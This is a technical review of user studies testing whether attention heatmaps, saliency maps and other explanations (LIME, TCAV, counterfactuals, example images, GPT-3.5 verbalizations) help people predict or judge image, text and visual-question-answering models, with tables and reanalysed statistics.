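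The design of *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a study of written explanations, would allow a stricter version of this test. All 160 participants saw the same images, questions and answers, but only half also saw explanations. Participants judged each answer and said whether they believed the system could identify shapes, colours and materials and understand the scene as a whole. Repeating the study with heatmaps instead of written explanations would test whether a well-placed highlight makes people credit a model with abilities it lacks.

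### Newer models, and a case where location does matter

Few user studies have examined heatmaps for recent vision-language models, which combine image processing with a language model. Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, built a model that answers questions about scanned pages. It first produces a heatmap of the regions relevant to the question, then draws a box around the predicted location of the answer, and finally reads the answer from inside the box alone. The researchers trained the heatmap to imitate the relevance scores of a document search system; it does not show attention weights.

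Seventeen people each judged six answers, four of them right and two wrong, with the heatmap and the box in view. They accepted 88% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones. They rated the box higher than the heatmap, with averages for right answers of 6.19 out of 7 for the box's quality and 4.4 for the heatmap's relevance. Participants largely agreed that the box helped them verify answers (6 out of 7) but were roughly neutral on whether the heatmap matched where they would have looked (3.71).

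These scores are far above the 57% to 76% of the VQA experiments, perhaps because this model can read only what is inside the box. It will nearly always fail if the box is in the wrong place, so the location is a good clue to whether the answer is right, although judging by location misleads people about ordinary attention maps. On a validation set of almost 5,000 questions, the box covered 70% of the true answer's area when the model was right and 13% when it was wrong. In the experiment by Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, the corresponding figures for relevance were practically equal.

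A second task supports this reading. Participants saw the page, the heatmap and the box without the model's answer, and tried to answer the question themselves. They answered correctly in 88% of cases where the model had been right and 15% of cases where it had been wrong. Their confidence also fell from 6.4 to 3.35 out of 7 when the model had been wrong, which means many of them noticed that the box didn't help. But each task included only two wrong answers from the model, so the results may depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

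Indrehus and colleagues also did not include a group without explanations. Participants could read the scanned pages themselves, so they might have spotted the two wrong answers without a box. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) keeps people from solving the problem themselves by hiding the image. Participants judge a vision-language model's answers from its written explanations and, in some conditions, a score for the quality of the explanation. The experiment also counts the wrong answers people believed separately from the right answers they rejected. A heatmap can't be understood without the image underneath, so studies of heatmaps and boxes need to compare against people who see the same image with nothing marked on it.

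## Do highlighted words help people predict a text classifier?

A highlighted word has a meaning of its own, which a highlighted patch of an image often lacks. Someone who sees "tedious" highlighted in a film review can guess that the classifier called the review negative. This makes text highlights easy to use, but it also makes the experiments hard to interpret, because the guess may come from the word, from reading the review, or from some understanding of how the classifier works.

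### Guessing the output from a handful of words

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, compared attention with other ways of choosing important words. Their explainer program picks a few words from a text and passes them to a reader, who guesses the classifier's output. The score is the share of texts on which the guess matches that output, whether or not the classifier was right. The classifiers were recurrent networks with an attention layer, similar to those that Jain and Wallace debated with Wiegreffe and Pinter.

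Treviso and Martins used both people and a simple program as readers. Two people per task worked through 200 texts. For film reviews, they saw only a shuffled cloud of words from the review, usually five. The other task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. For this, they saw the second sentence in full and usually four words from the first. Nobody saw an attention heatmap, since the attention weights only determined which words appeared. The program was trained to do the reader's job by adding up a learned weight for each word.

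The attention method picked the words with the largest attention weights. The gradient method picked the words with the largest product of gradient and input. Erasure blanked out the word with the most attention, ran the classifier again, and repeated this until it had enough words. A fourth explainer was a network that Treviso and Martins trained together with the program that read its messages.

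| How the words were chosen | Film reviews, people | Film reviews, program | Sentence pairs, people | Sentence pairs, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attention weights | 89.25% | 93.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Erasure | 89.25% | 94.0% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| Gradients | 73.5% | 84.5% | 65.75% | 72.5% |
| Explainer trained with the program | 96.75% | 98.5% | 58.0% | 93.5% |

On film reviews, people scored 16 points higher with attention than with gradients. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of reviews, but it comes from only two readers. The six-point gap on sentence pairs could be chance. The tie between attention and erasure means little, because erasure uses attention to find its words, and the two methods shared 85% of their words on film reviews. Showing people more words did not help. They scored 86.5% with a variant of attention that gives most words a weight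 of exactly zero and shows all the others, an average of 27 per review.

Attention's advantage over gradients was even larger in machine translation, which Treviso and Martins tested only with a program as the reader. The program received the translation so far and predicted the system's next word. It was right 22% of the time with no word from the source sentence, 35% with one source word chosen by gradients, and 63% with one chosen by attention.

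### Words that carry the label

These scores show that a few words with high attention are usually enough for a reader to predict the classifier's output. They don't show that the reader has learned why the classifier produced it. One of the reviews praises a documentary about the Chinese workers who make beads for Mardi Gras, and mentions their horrible pay. The words with the most attention were "excellent", "great", "film", "movie" and "besides". A reader will correctly answer "positive" without learning how the classifier dealt with "horrible", or whether it would still answer "positive" if "excellent" were removed.

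The jointly trained explainer shows that a method can communicate almost perfectly with another program and still be of little use to people. For the same review, it sent only "great" and "excellent". Its training rewarded it for conveying the classifier's output, which it could sometimes see during training before choosing its words. Treviso and Martins worried that the explainer and the program reading its messages would settle on a trivial code, so they barred the explainer from using common function words and added a training term that tied it to the classifier's internal states. When they let the explainer see the output every time, the other program's score on film reviews rose to 99.9%, and the explainer used a much less varied set of words. On sentence pairs, the program correctly identified the classifier's output from the messages 93.5% of the time, while people did so only 58%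 of the time and marked themselves as unsure in 65% of those cases.

### Readers who solve the task instead

People may also score high by judging the text themselves and ignoring the classifier. On sentence pairs, people who saw the words chosen by attention were asked to predict the classifier's label. Their answers matched the *true* label 82.75% of the time and the classifier's label only 72% of the time.

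Suppose a classifier is right on a share $a$ of texts, a reader who pays no attention to it is right on a share $r$, and their mistakes are unrelated. With two possible labels, they agree on a share

$$ar + (1-a)(1-r)$$

The film classifier was right on 91.8% of its test set, and people shown the attention words named the true label 88.25% of the time. With these figures, the formula gives 82% agreement for people with no insight into the classifier. Measured agreement was 89.25%, so people could have earned most of that score, but perhaps not all of it, by judging the film.

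What matters is how readers did when the classifier was wrong. Treviso and Martins don't report this, but their figures allow an estimate. With two labels, a reader who matches a wrong output must be wrong about the review. If the classifier errs on a share $w$ of reviews and readers match a share $s$ of those errors, then

$$\text{agreement with classifier} - \text{agreement with truth} = w(2s-1)$$

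For attention, the left side is 89.25 − 88.25, or one point. If the 200 reviews contained errors at the same rate as the full test set, $w$ is 0.082 and $s$ is about 56% for attention, 53% for gradients and 96% for the jointly trained explainer. These estimates are rough because only about 16 of the reviews were misclassified. They suggest that people who saw the attention words predicted the classifier's mistakes little better than chance. If people had judged the misclassified reviews as accurately as usual, they would have matched the classifier on only 12% of them, but ambiguous words would also raise that figure to about 50%. The jointly trained explainer had learned to transmit the classifier's label, and it did so even when the label was wrong.

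### Predicting outputs for new texts

Hase and Bansal never asked participants to predict the output for the same text that an explanation described, so participants could not read the answer off the explanation. In the forward test, participants also could not score well just by labeling the texts correctly, because the correct labels matched the model's output only 50% of the time.

They recruited 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions. Half the experiment used sentences from film reviews, and the other half used census records, from which a classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on census records. Each then saw one of five kinds of explanation:

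- LIME listed five words or attributes with positive or negative weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence nearly guarantees the output.
- The prototype method showed the most similar case among those stored in the classifier, and which words made it similar. This required a separate classifier built for the purpose.
- The decision boundary method changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
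- The composite combined all four.

The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 (p = 0.014) | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 (p = 0.032) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

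The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data. Only LIME on census records and the prototype method on counterfactuals made a significant difference. Even these two results are uncertain, because the table has 20 comparisons and about one in 20 will pass the 5% threshold by chance. The nonsignificant results are also uncertain, because each combination of method and data had roughly four participants. The 95% interval for LIME on film reviews, for example, runs from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about eleven.

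Two of the items show when a list of weighted words helps people predict the output and when it doesn't. In the first, the classifier rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a modest negative one. The altered version kept the two positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so participants could work out that the output would stay positive. Five of six who had seen the LIME or prototype explanation got it right, compared with three of six before. The second item began as "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the classifier also rated as positive. The altered version swapped three words, and the output became negative. Those words were among the five LIME listed, but their weights were tiny compared with a baseline that favoured "positive" regardless of the words.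 Only seven of 13 participants predicted the change. LIME's weights cover only the words in the original text, but the altered output depends partly on the replacement words.

The difference between the two kinds of data may arise because every census record has the same attributes. A participant who learns that the classifier relies heavily on one of them can apply this to the next record, whereas two film reviews may share hardly any of the words that affect the classifier's predictions. Participants also couldn't consult the examples while predicting, and some told Hase and Bansal that it was difficult to remember what they had learned.

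### Changing the classifier's mind

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, dealt with the memory problem by giving one test item after every two training items. They also chose a task people can hardly do, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People were right about 60% of the time, while BERT, an early transformer, was right 89.8% of the time.

The 173 participants first guessed the classifier's output for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident in its original answer, without changing the opinion the review expressed. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We", but could not add a complaint about rude staff. After each edit, the program showed the new output and confidence. During training, it also updated the highlights for participants in the explanation groups, but nobody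 saw highlights during the test. People tried an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the classifier respond to about 225 different texts.

For BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another from integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Two more groups saw highlights from a much simpler linear model, which gives each word a fixed weight. Arora and colleagues trained this model to reproduce BERT's labels on 13,700 extra hotel reviews, and it matched BERT on 88.2% of them. One of these two groups also saw, during its training, a list of the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake".

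| Shown during training | Correct guesses of BERT's output | Average fall in confidence at test | Outputs flipped at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Weights of the linear model | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| The same weights plus the word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

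Neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped at test, although integrated gradients had helped while the highlights were on the screen. The linear model's weights and word lists together produced a clear improvement. The improvement from its highlights alone just missed significance, so the lists probably account for much of the combined effect. People can use a list to find words to add, whereas highlights only mark words already in the text. In the group with the lists, about 18% of the insertions at test contained a listed word.

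None of the explanations improved people's guesses. The control group's score was almost exactly the 58% that the formula above gives for someone who is 60% accurate and ignores BERT. Highlights didn't help with a separate linear classifier either, even though they showed the exact weights behind each output. People guessed its output correctly 53.1% of the time without highlights and 54.5% with them. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may pick up a few associations without being able to work out how all the words in a review add up. Someone who knows that one word pushes towards "fake" can make a useful edit, but to predict the output they also have to account for the rest of the review.

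Participants followed the highlights even when the highlights were of little help. Random edits would have fallen on the most highlighted fifth of the words about 20% of the time. With LIME, 67% of first substitutions fell there, more than with any other method. But editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear model.

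### What this implies for attention weights

Neither Hase and Bansal nor Arora and colleagues showed participants attention weights. Hase and Bansal based their film classifier on the hierarchical attention network, so it presumably had attention weights they could have shown, but participants saw other explanations.

Part of the result should still apply to attention heatmaps. Like a LIME display, a heatmap marks only words in the one text it describes, so viewers must infer a rule for the next text from a few coloured examples. Attention weights also lack LIME's positive and negative signs. If people can't predict the classifier's output for an altered review after learning which words counted for and against the original output, they are unlikely to do better with a display that doesn't distinguish the two.

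The estimates do not apply to attention heatmaps. The gradients that did worse than attention in the word-cloud experiment were simpler than integrated gradients, and Treviso and Martins did not include LIME, so attention might pick more useful words than either method. Their readers also judged the same text the words came from. Adding a group with attention heatmaps to the hotel review experiment would answer this question directly. For now, the closest evidence is from the visual question answering study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in which real attention heatmaps made no significant difference to people's predictions.

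### Putting the colours into words

A sentence describing a heatmap's scores might be easier to read than the heatmap itself. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two BERT classifiers, one for film reviews and one that sorted news articles into four topics. The heatmaps showed integrated gradients, with red for words that supported the predicted label and blue for words that counted against it. One kind of description put the highest-scoring words into fixed sentence templates. For the other, the language model GPT-3.5 received every word with its score and explained the prediction in its own words. For film reviews, the study also included a plain selection of important words, made using Treviso and Martins's method.

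Ten participants with degrees in computational linguistics each saw 340 explanations alongside the full texts and guessed the classifier's output. The classifier was wrong on a quarter of the reviews and almost half of the news articles.

| Explanation | Reviews, all | Reviews, classifier wrong | News, all | News, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 74.5% | 79.8% | 70.2% |
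| Selected words | 85.9% | 58.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Template sentences | 87.5% | 63.9% | 79.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-3.5 description | 94.1% | 84.7% | 77.6% | 64.5% |

These figures imply that when the classifier was right, people scored 95 to 97% on reviews and 88 to 89% on news, whichever explanation they saw. Nearly all the differences between explanations come from the classifier's mistakes, which included only 20 reviews. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the lower scores on mistakes to belief bias: people who think they know the true label are hard to convince that the classifier gave another. This is another example of task-solving, and it affected every explanation format.

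Even so, matching 74.5% of the mistakes on film reviews is far better than someone could do by judging the reviews alone, probably because the explanations reveal the output. If "boring" is red, the prediction must have been "negative", whereas an attention heatmap would also colour "boring" if the classifier had attended to it and still predicted "positive". The study had no group without explanations and no test on new texts, so it can rank the formats but can't show that any of them taught people about the classifier.

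Participants rated the GPT-3.5 descriptions most helpful for both tasks, although their accuracy on news was lowest with these descriptions. For reviews, the average rating was 5.80 out of 7, compared with 4.73 for heatmaps. The descriptions were fluent but didn't reliably explain the scores. GPT-3.5 correctly explained what a negative score meant in all of its descriptions of news articles, but in only 72.5% of its descriptions of reviews. In one case it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". Feldhus and colleagues also trained another language model to recover the classifier's output from the descriptions alone. On reviews, it scored 81% with GPT-3.5's text and 94% with the templates. People may have liked the GPT-3.5 descriptions because they added associations and context that make a prediction sound reasonable, even though the classifier may not have used either.

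Developers have since built tools that combine heatmaps with written explanations. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes one that draws a heatmap of how strongly each input token influenced each generated token. The tool then prompts a language model to explain the heatmap, using the image and a rule-based summary of the highest scores. The summary should make the explanation less likely to include invented scores, but that doesn't establish whether users get better at predicting the output of the model being explained.

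### Predicting newer models

In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) report large gains in a more recent experiment with people. They trained classifiers that sort the words of a text into 20 learned concepts and base their output only on how strongly each concept is present. The explanation highlights the passages that belong to a concept. These highlights come from an attention mechanism that divides each word's weights among concepts, whereas an ordinary attention heatmap shows weights divided among words.

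On beer reviews, people predicted the output 98.3% of the time with these explanations and 80.8% of the time without any. On news, the figures were 86.7% and 70.8%. People also did better with three rival methods than without explanations, scoring 83 to 97% on beer and 78 to 83% on news. But participants saw the explanation for the text they were judging, so the highlights could have revealed the label, as in the word-cloud experiment. Sun and colleagues also picked these two tasks because people had done worst on them without explanations. Some of those low scores were probably due to chance, so comparing against them will overstate the gain.

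Other researchers have replaced human participants with language models, which are much cheaper. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined whether these language models use the explanations. The language model read examples of a classifier's outputs, in some conditions with importance scores for the words, and then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts without explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the new texts, so a language model that always gave the true label would score 50%.

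On several datasets, a stand-in that had seen the task description and class names, but no examples or explanations, scored above 70%. Even if it matched every correct output, it must also have matched more than 40% of the wrong ones, since (100 + 40) / 2 = 70. It could do this because texts that mislead one model often mislead another. Balancing right and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal did, therefore doesn't fully remove the advantage of being able to solve the task. A person who is confused by the same reviews as the classifier will predict some of its errors without understanding it. This may partly explain why the students in Hase and Bansal's experiment scored 62.7% on reviews before they saw any explanations. Separating this advantage from the effect of the explanations requires a comparison with the same people, or a similar group, without explanations.

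Word scores from LIME improved the main stand-in's predictions by a small but significant amount, while explanations of all kinds made a fourth, weaker model slightly worse. The clearest gains were on a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the stand-ins did poorly without help. Telling the model to imitate the classifier did not solve the problem and generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues also replaced the class names with neutral labels such as "Class 1", and the best explanation was then one that only named the class behind each label. They used fairly small models without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger stand-ins may behave differently. They did not test attention weights.

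When a model writes text instead of choosing a label, much of the importance can fall outside the question, so highlighting words in the question can also mislead readers about what produced the answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports that, for a set of factual questions, the question received 25% of the total importance score and the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, received 10%. The words the model had already generated received 29%, and formatting tokens received the remaining 36%, much of it on the token that marks the start of the text. Recalculating the scores for the prompt alone replaced almost half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens.

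Highlighting single words also can't show how one part of an input relates to another, which was the point of the sentence-pair task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes highlights that link a word or phrase in one part of the input to its counterpart in another. A reader could see, for example, that the model had connected "asleep" in one sentence with "running" in the next. Such links might help people predict the output for a new pair of sentences, but a test of this would need to hide the new pair's own links.

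## Do other explanations of image classifiers help more than heatmaps?

The experiments on text mostly compared highlights with other highlights. Researchers can also explain an image classifier's prediction by showing other photographs, naming a property such as stripes, or pointing out what would have to change for the prediction to be different. Some experiments have found that people do better with such explanations than with heatmaps. The heatmaps in these comparisons were all other kinds of saliency map, and none of them showed attention weights.

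### What a map of locations leaves out

Grad-CAM, a common choice of heatmap in these comparisons, starts from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. This layer produces a stack of small grids. Each grid responds to some pattern, such as stripes or redness, and its values show how strongly the pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives every grid a weight, which is the average effect that a small rise in its values would have on the score $y^c$ of class $c$. It then adds up the weighted grids and drops negative values:

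$$\alpha_m = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^m_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map}_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_m \alpha_m A^m_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $A^m$ is grid $m$ and $Z$ is the number of its cells. The sum over $m$ discards the information about which pattern mattered. If the heatmap highlights a bird's wing, the viewer can't tell whether the network used its colour, shape or stripes. The viewer also can't see which other species the network nearly predicted.

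Concept-based explanations name the pattern and leave out the location. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a method of this kind called TCAV. Its user collects pictures of a concept, say stripes, and some random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by the network's internal activations $f(I)$, and the direction $v$ that separates them stands for the concept. For an image $I$, the method computes

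$$S = \nabla g_c(f(I)) \cdot v$$

where $g_c$ turns activations into the score for class $c$. If $S$ is positive for a photograph of a zebra, a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. TCAV reports the share of zebra photographs for which this is so.

Counterfactual explanations show a change to the input that would lead to a different output. The method in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) takes a second photograph that the network assigns to another class, and looks for a region of it that would change the network's output to that class if it replaced a region of the first photograph. The viewer learns what the other class was and what distinguishes the two. Example-based explanations show training images that the network represents similarly to the new one, and the viewer has to compare them.

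*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* also reports an experiment on whether saliency maps show people what a network relied on. The researchers trained networks on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a caption printed on each, then removed the captions to find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the words. Fifty online workers rated how much the picture and the caption had each mattered, using maps made with integrated gradients or SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image). Their ratings put the two in the right order 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A map can highlight both the picture and the caption, and people have no good way of adding up the colour in each. The workers did not see TCAV's scores, so the experiment doesn't establish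 that people would have understood those better.

### Five heatmaps and three alternatives

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, compared a wide range of explanation methods. They randomly divided 180 students with no background in computer vision into nine groups. All the students saw photographs of birds and the species that VGG-16, a convolutional network, had predicted. Eight groups also saw explanations. All the students then took a test of how well they understood the network.

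The title of the paper is misleading because none of the five methods that Akula and Zhu call attention-based uses attention weights. The methods are CAM (a forerunner of Grad-CAM), Grad-CAM, LIME, relevance propagation and SmoothGrad, and VGG-16 has no attention layer. Akula and Zhu present the experiment as a follow-up to Jain and Wallace's, asking whether attention helps people in tasks where it is faithful, but their results concern saliency maps in general. The three alternatives were the counterfactual method described above, TCAV, and CEM, a contrastive method that marks what is enough to produce the output and what must be absent.

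Their measures of trust are well chosen. If $C$ is the set of images the network gets right and $W$ the set it gets wrong, then

$$\text{justified positive trust} = \frac{\text{images in } C \text{ that the person expects it to get right}}{\text{all images in } C}$$

$$\text{justified negative trust} = \frac{\text{images in } W \text{ that the person expects it to get wrong}}{\text{all images in } W}$$

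The second one measures justified distrust. Their third measure, reliance, is proportional to the sum of the first two. This sum doesn't rise when a heatmap merely makes people more trusting, and neither does the average of the two rates in the earlier example of the 100 cases.

Akula and Zhu report that none of the heatmap groups differed significantly from the group without explanations in trust, distrust or reliance, while the groups with TCAV and counterfactuals scored significantly higher than the heatmap groups. They don't report averages, intervals or p-values for these results, or the number of test images. The missing figures matter most for the finding of no difference, because the groups were small. With about 20 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so heatmaps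 could have helped a fair amount without the difference reaching significance.

The paper does give the students' ratings of the explanations, on a scale from 0 to 9:

| Rating | Five heatmap methods (range) | TCAV | CEM | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1.5–2.1 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Sufficient | 1.1–2.4 | 8.1 | 5.95 | 7.9 |
| Right detail | 1.5–3.4 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Confidence | 2.8–4.8 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
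| Understandable | 3.1–4.5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Accurate | 2.9–4.1 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

People rated one explanation five points more useful than another, a very large gap, but the differences in confidence, understandability and accuracy were not significant. It is odd that people found one explanation so much more useful without finding it clearly easier to understand. Akula and Zhu repeated these ratings with four people per group and got similar results, but did not resolve the discrepancy.

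They also asked people to compare the reliability of three networks. ResNet-50 is better than VGG-16, which is better than the older AlexNet. Since all three classified every image in this test correctly, only the explanations could reveal which network was better. Counterfactuals worked best, and TCAV and CEM also beat having no explanation, but the heatmaps did not. Again there are no figures for these results. In a last experiment, with eight people over several sessions, reliance grew more slowly with heatmaps than with no explanation.

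### A similar experiment with the figures

Akula, Zhu and colleagues had already tested the same eight methods in *CX-ToM* (2021) and published the scores there. The photographs showed 80 kinds of objects and animals. Each group had either 12 laypeople or five people who had trained image classifiers. Participants studied 25 images with the network's outputs and, in most groups, explanations. They then predicted the network's output for eight new images without explanations.

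| Explanation during study | Laypeople | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| CAM | 24.0% | 37.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| Relevance propagation | 31.1% | 51.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| LIME | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| TCAV | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| CEM | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Counterfactuals | 50.9% | 64.5% |

The three alternatives again scored highest, but every heatmap group also beat the group without explanations, and laypeople with LIME did nearly as well as those with TCAV. In its text, *CX-ToM* lists SmoothGrad among the methods that made no significant difference. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the SmoothGrad group scored 16 points above the group without explanations and the stated spread within each group is about three points. The spread is also puzzling, because with eight test images each correct answer is worth 12.5 points.

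The results changed again in smaller follow-up tests. With ResNet-50 in place of VGG-16 and four laypeople per group, LIME fell to 26.9%, while TCAV scored 42.2% and counterfactuals 38.1%. When groups of four had to choose whether AlexNet or ResNet-50 was more reliable, people with Grad-CAM chose correctly, though without much confidence (2.6 out of 9). The method from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* did not lead people to the right choice. The 2022 paper reports the opposite for both methods. Together, the two papers make it likely that concepts and counterfactuals help more than these heatmaps, but they are not good evidence that heatmaps are useless.

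### A small gain from maps on example images

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) did find a benefit from saliency maps. Its 64 participants had technical backgrounds and predicted whether a version of VGG-16 would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could consult 12 similar training images. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported one that wasn't there in the other three. Half the participants saw a relevance propagation map next to each training image. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were judging, so the maps could not reveal the answer.

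People who saw the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra correct prediction per person across 14 photographs. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 11 points. Everyone judged the same 14 photographs, so even if the difference between the groups is real, it might not hold for other images. A bar chart of the network's ten highest scores did not significantly change accuracy, and neither the maps nor the chart changed people's confidence.

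Participants did best when the network was right (79.4%) and much worse when it reported an animal that wasn't there (46.9%) or missed one that was (36.7%). Alqaraawi and colleagues describe the last two figures as worse than chance, which is true if chance means 50%. But participants expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time. Someone who guessed "right" at random that often would identify 32.7% of the network's errors. Participants identified about 42%, so they had some ability to tell its errors from its correct answers.

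The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the errors, 49.2% and 43.8%, which fit the other results if they refer only to people who saw maps. If so, the maps raised people's accuracy from about 30% to 44% when the network missed an animal and from 45% to 49% when it reported one that wasn't there, and made almost no difference when the network was right. That would be better than if the maps had only made people warier of the network, which would have lowered their accuracy when it was right. However, this result rests on four photographs of missed animals, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about separate kinds of outcome.

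The maps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. When people were asked what the network was sensitive to, 84% of the features named by those with maps were things a map can mark, such as ears, legs or outlines, compared with 55% for those without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background, colour or image quality. If the network missed a horse because the photograph was dark, a map that draws attention to the legs could make the error harder to predict.

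*Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found no such benefit for a network that detects vehicles in street scenes. In the experiment, 68 people studied 32 images with the network's hits, misses and false alarms marked, and some also saw gradient-based saliency maps. Both groups got better at predicting false alarms and at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the output, but the maps did not increase either improvement. Neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the network would miss. Eye tracking showed that people already looked at the parts of the scene that mattered to the network, which may be why the maps did not help. Like the visual question answering experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, this one suggests that people learn more from seeing a model's outputs than from seeing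 which parts of an image it used.

### Similar images instead of highlights

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) is the largest of these comparisons. Participants saw a photograph with the answer and confidence score of ResNet-34, another convolutional network, and judged whether the answer was correct. Of the 320 participants, 161 saw photographs from ImageNet, a collection covering 1,000 everyday categories, and 159 judged answers about dog breeds. Each person answered 30 test questions with one kind of display, and at least 30 people per dataset used each display.

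Some people saw only the photograph, the network's answer and its confidence score. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map or an extremal perturbation map, which marks the small areas that best preserve the network's score. As a control, another group saw a heatmap from a separate program that highlights the most conspicuous object in any picture and did not use ResNet-34. The last group saw the three most similar training images from the class the network had chosen.

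A third of the photographs were ordinary ones that the network got right, a third were ordinary ones it got wrong, and the rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool the network. Only the "all" columns in the table include the adversarial images.

| Shown with answer and confidence | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong | Dogs, all | Dogs, network right | Dogs, network wrong |
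|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 85.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 89.1% | 59.4% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 83.8% | 60.4% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 89.3% | 63.3% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar images than with Grad-CAM or the conspicuous-object map. The three heatmaps did not differ significantly from one another, even though the conspicuous-object map ignores what ResNet-34 used. On dog images, people did significantly worse with similar images or extremal perturbation than with no explanation, because they accepted more of the network's mistakes.

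Heatmaps look better when Nguyen and colleagues estimate how people would have done on ordinary images in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, people with only the confidence score would have been right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. Much of this gain comes from greater trust. Easy images that the network gets right are very common in ImageNet, and people accepted 92% of the network's answers to these without a map and 98% with Grad-CAM. Even the conspicuous-object map raised the figure to 96%.

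The researchers also examined three automatic scores that developers use in place of human tests. All three measure how well a heatmap matches a hand-drawn box around the object. Across images, the correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was at most 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other combinations. Only about two people judged each image with each display, so the accuracy figures were noisy, which would weaken any correlation. Still, people often judged correctly when the heatmap had missed the object, which makes sense if they were looking at the photograph rather than relying on the map.

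Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision took a version of the ImageNet test. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five with Grad-CAM 68.0%. This difference is uncertain, since a t-test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.09. The experts evidently didn't get much more out of the heatmaps than laypeople, who had scored 72.6% with Grad-CAM, although experts and laypeople judged different random selections of images.

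### Do examples give away the answer?

Nguyen and colleagues told participants the network's answer from the start. The similar images could therefore reveal whether the answer was correct, but not leak the answer itself. In one case, the network labeled a bee eater as a lorikeet. The similar images showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so a viewer could reject the answer without knowing anything about the network. A heatmap that highlights the bird gives the viewer nothing to compare it with.

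The results for dogs fit this account. When the network mistakes an Eskimo dog for a malamute, the most similar malamutes look almost the same as the dog in the photograph. A layperson sees four matching dogs and accepts the wrong answer. Similar images therefore helped people when they could judge the match themselves, but misled them otherwise.

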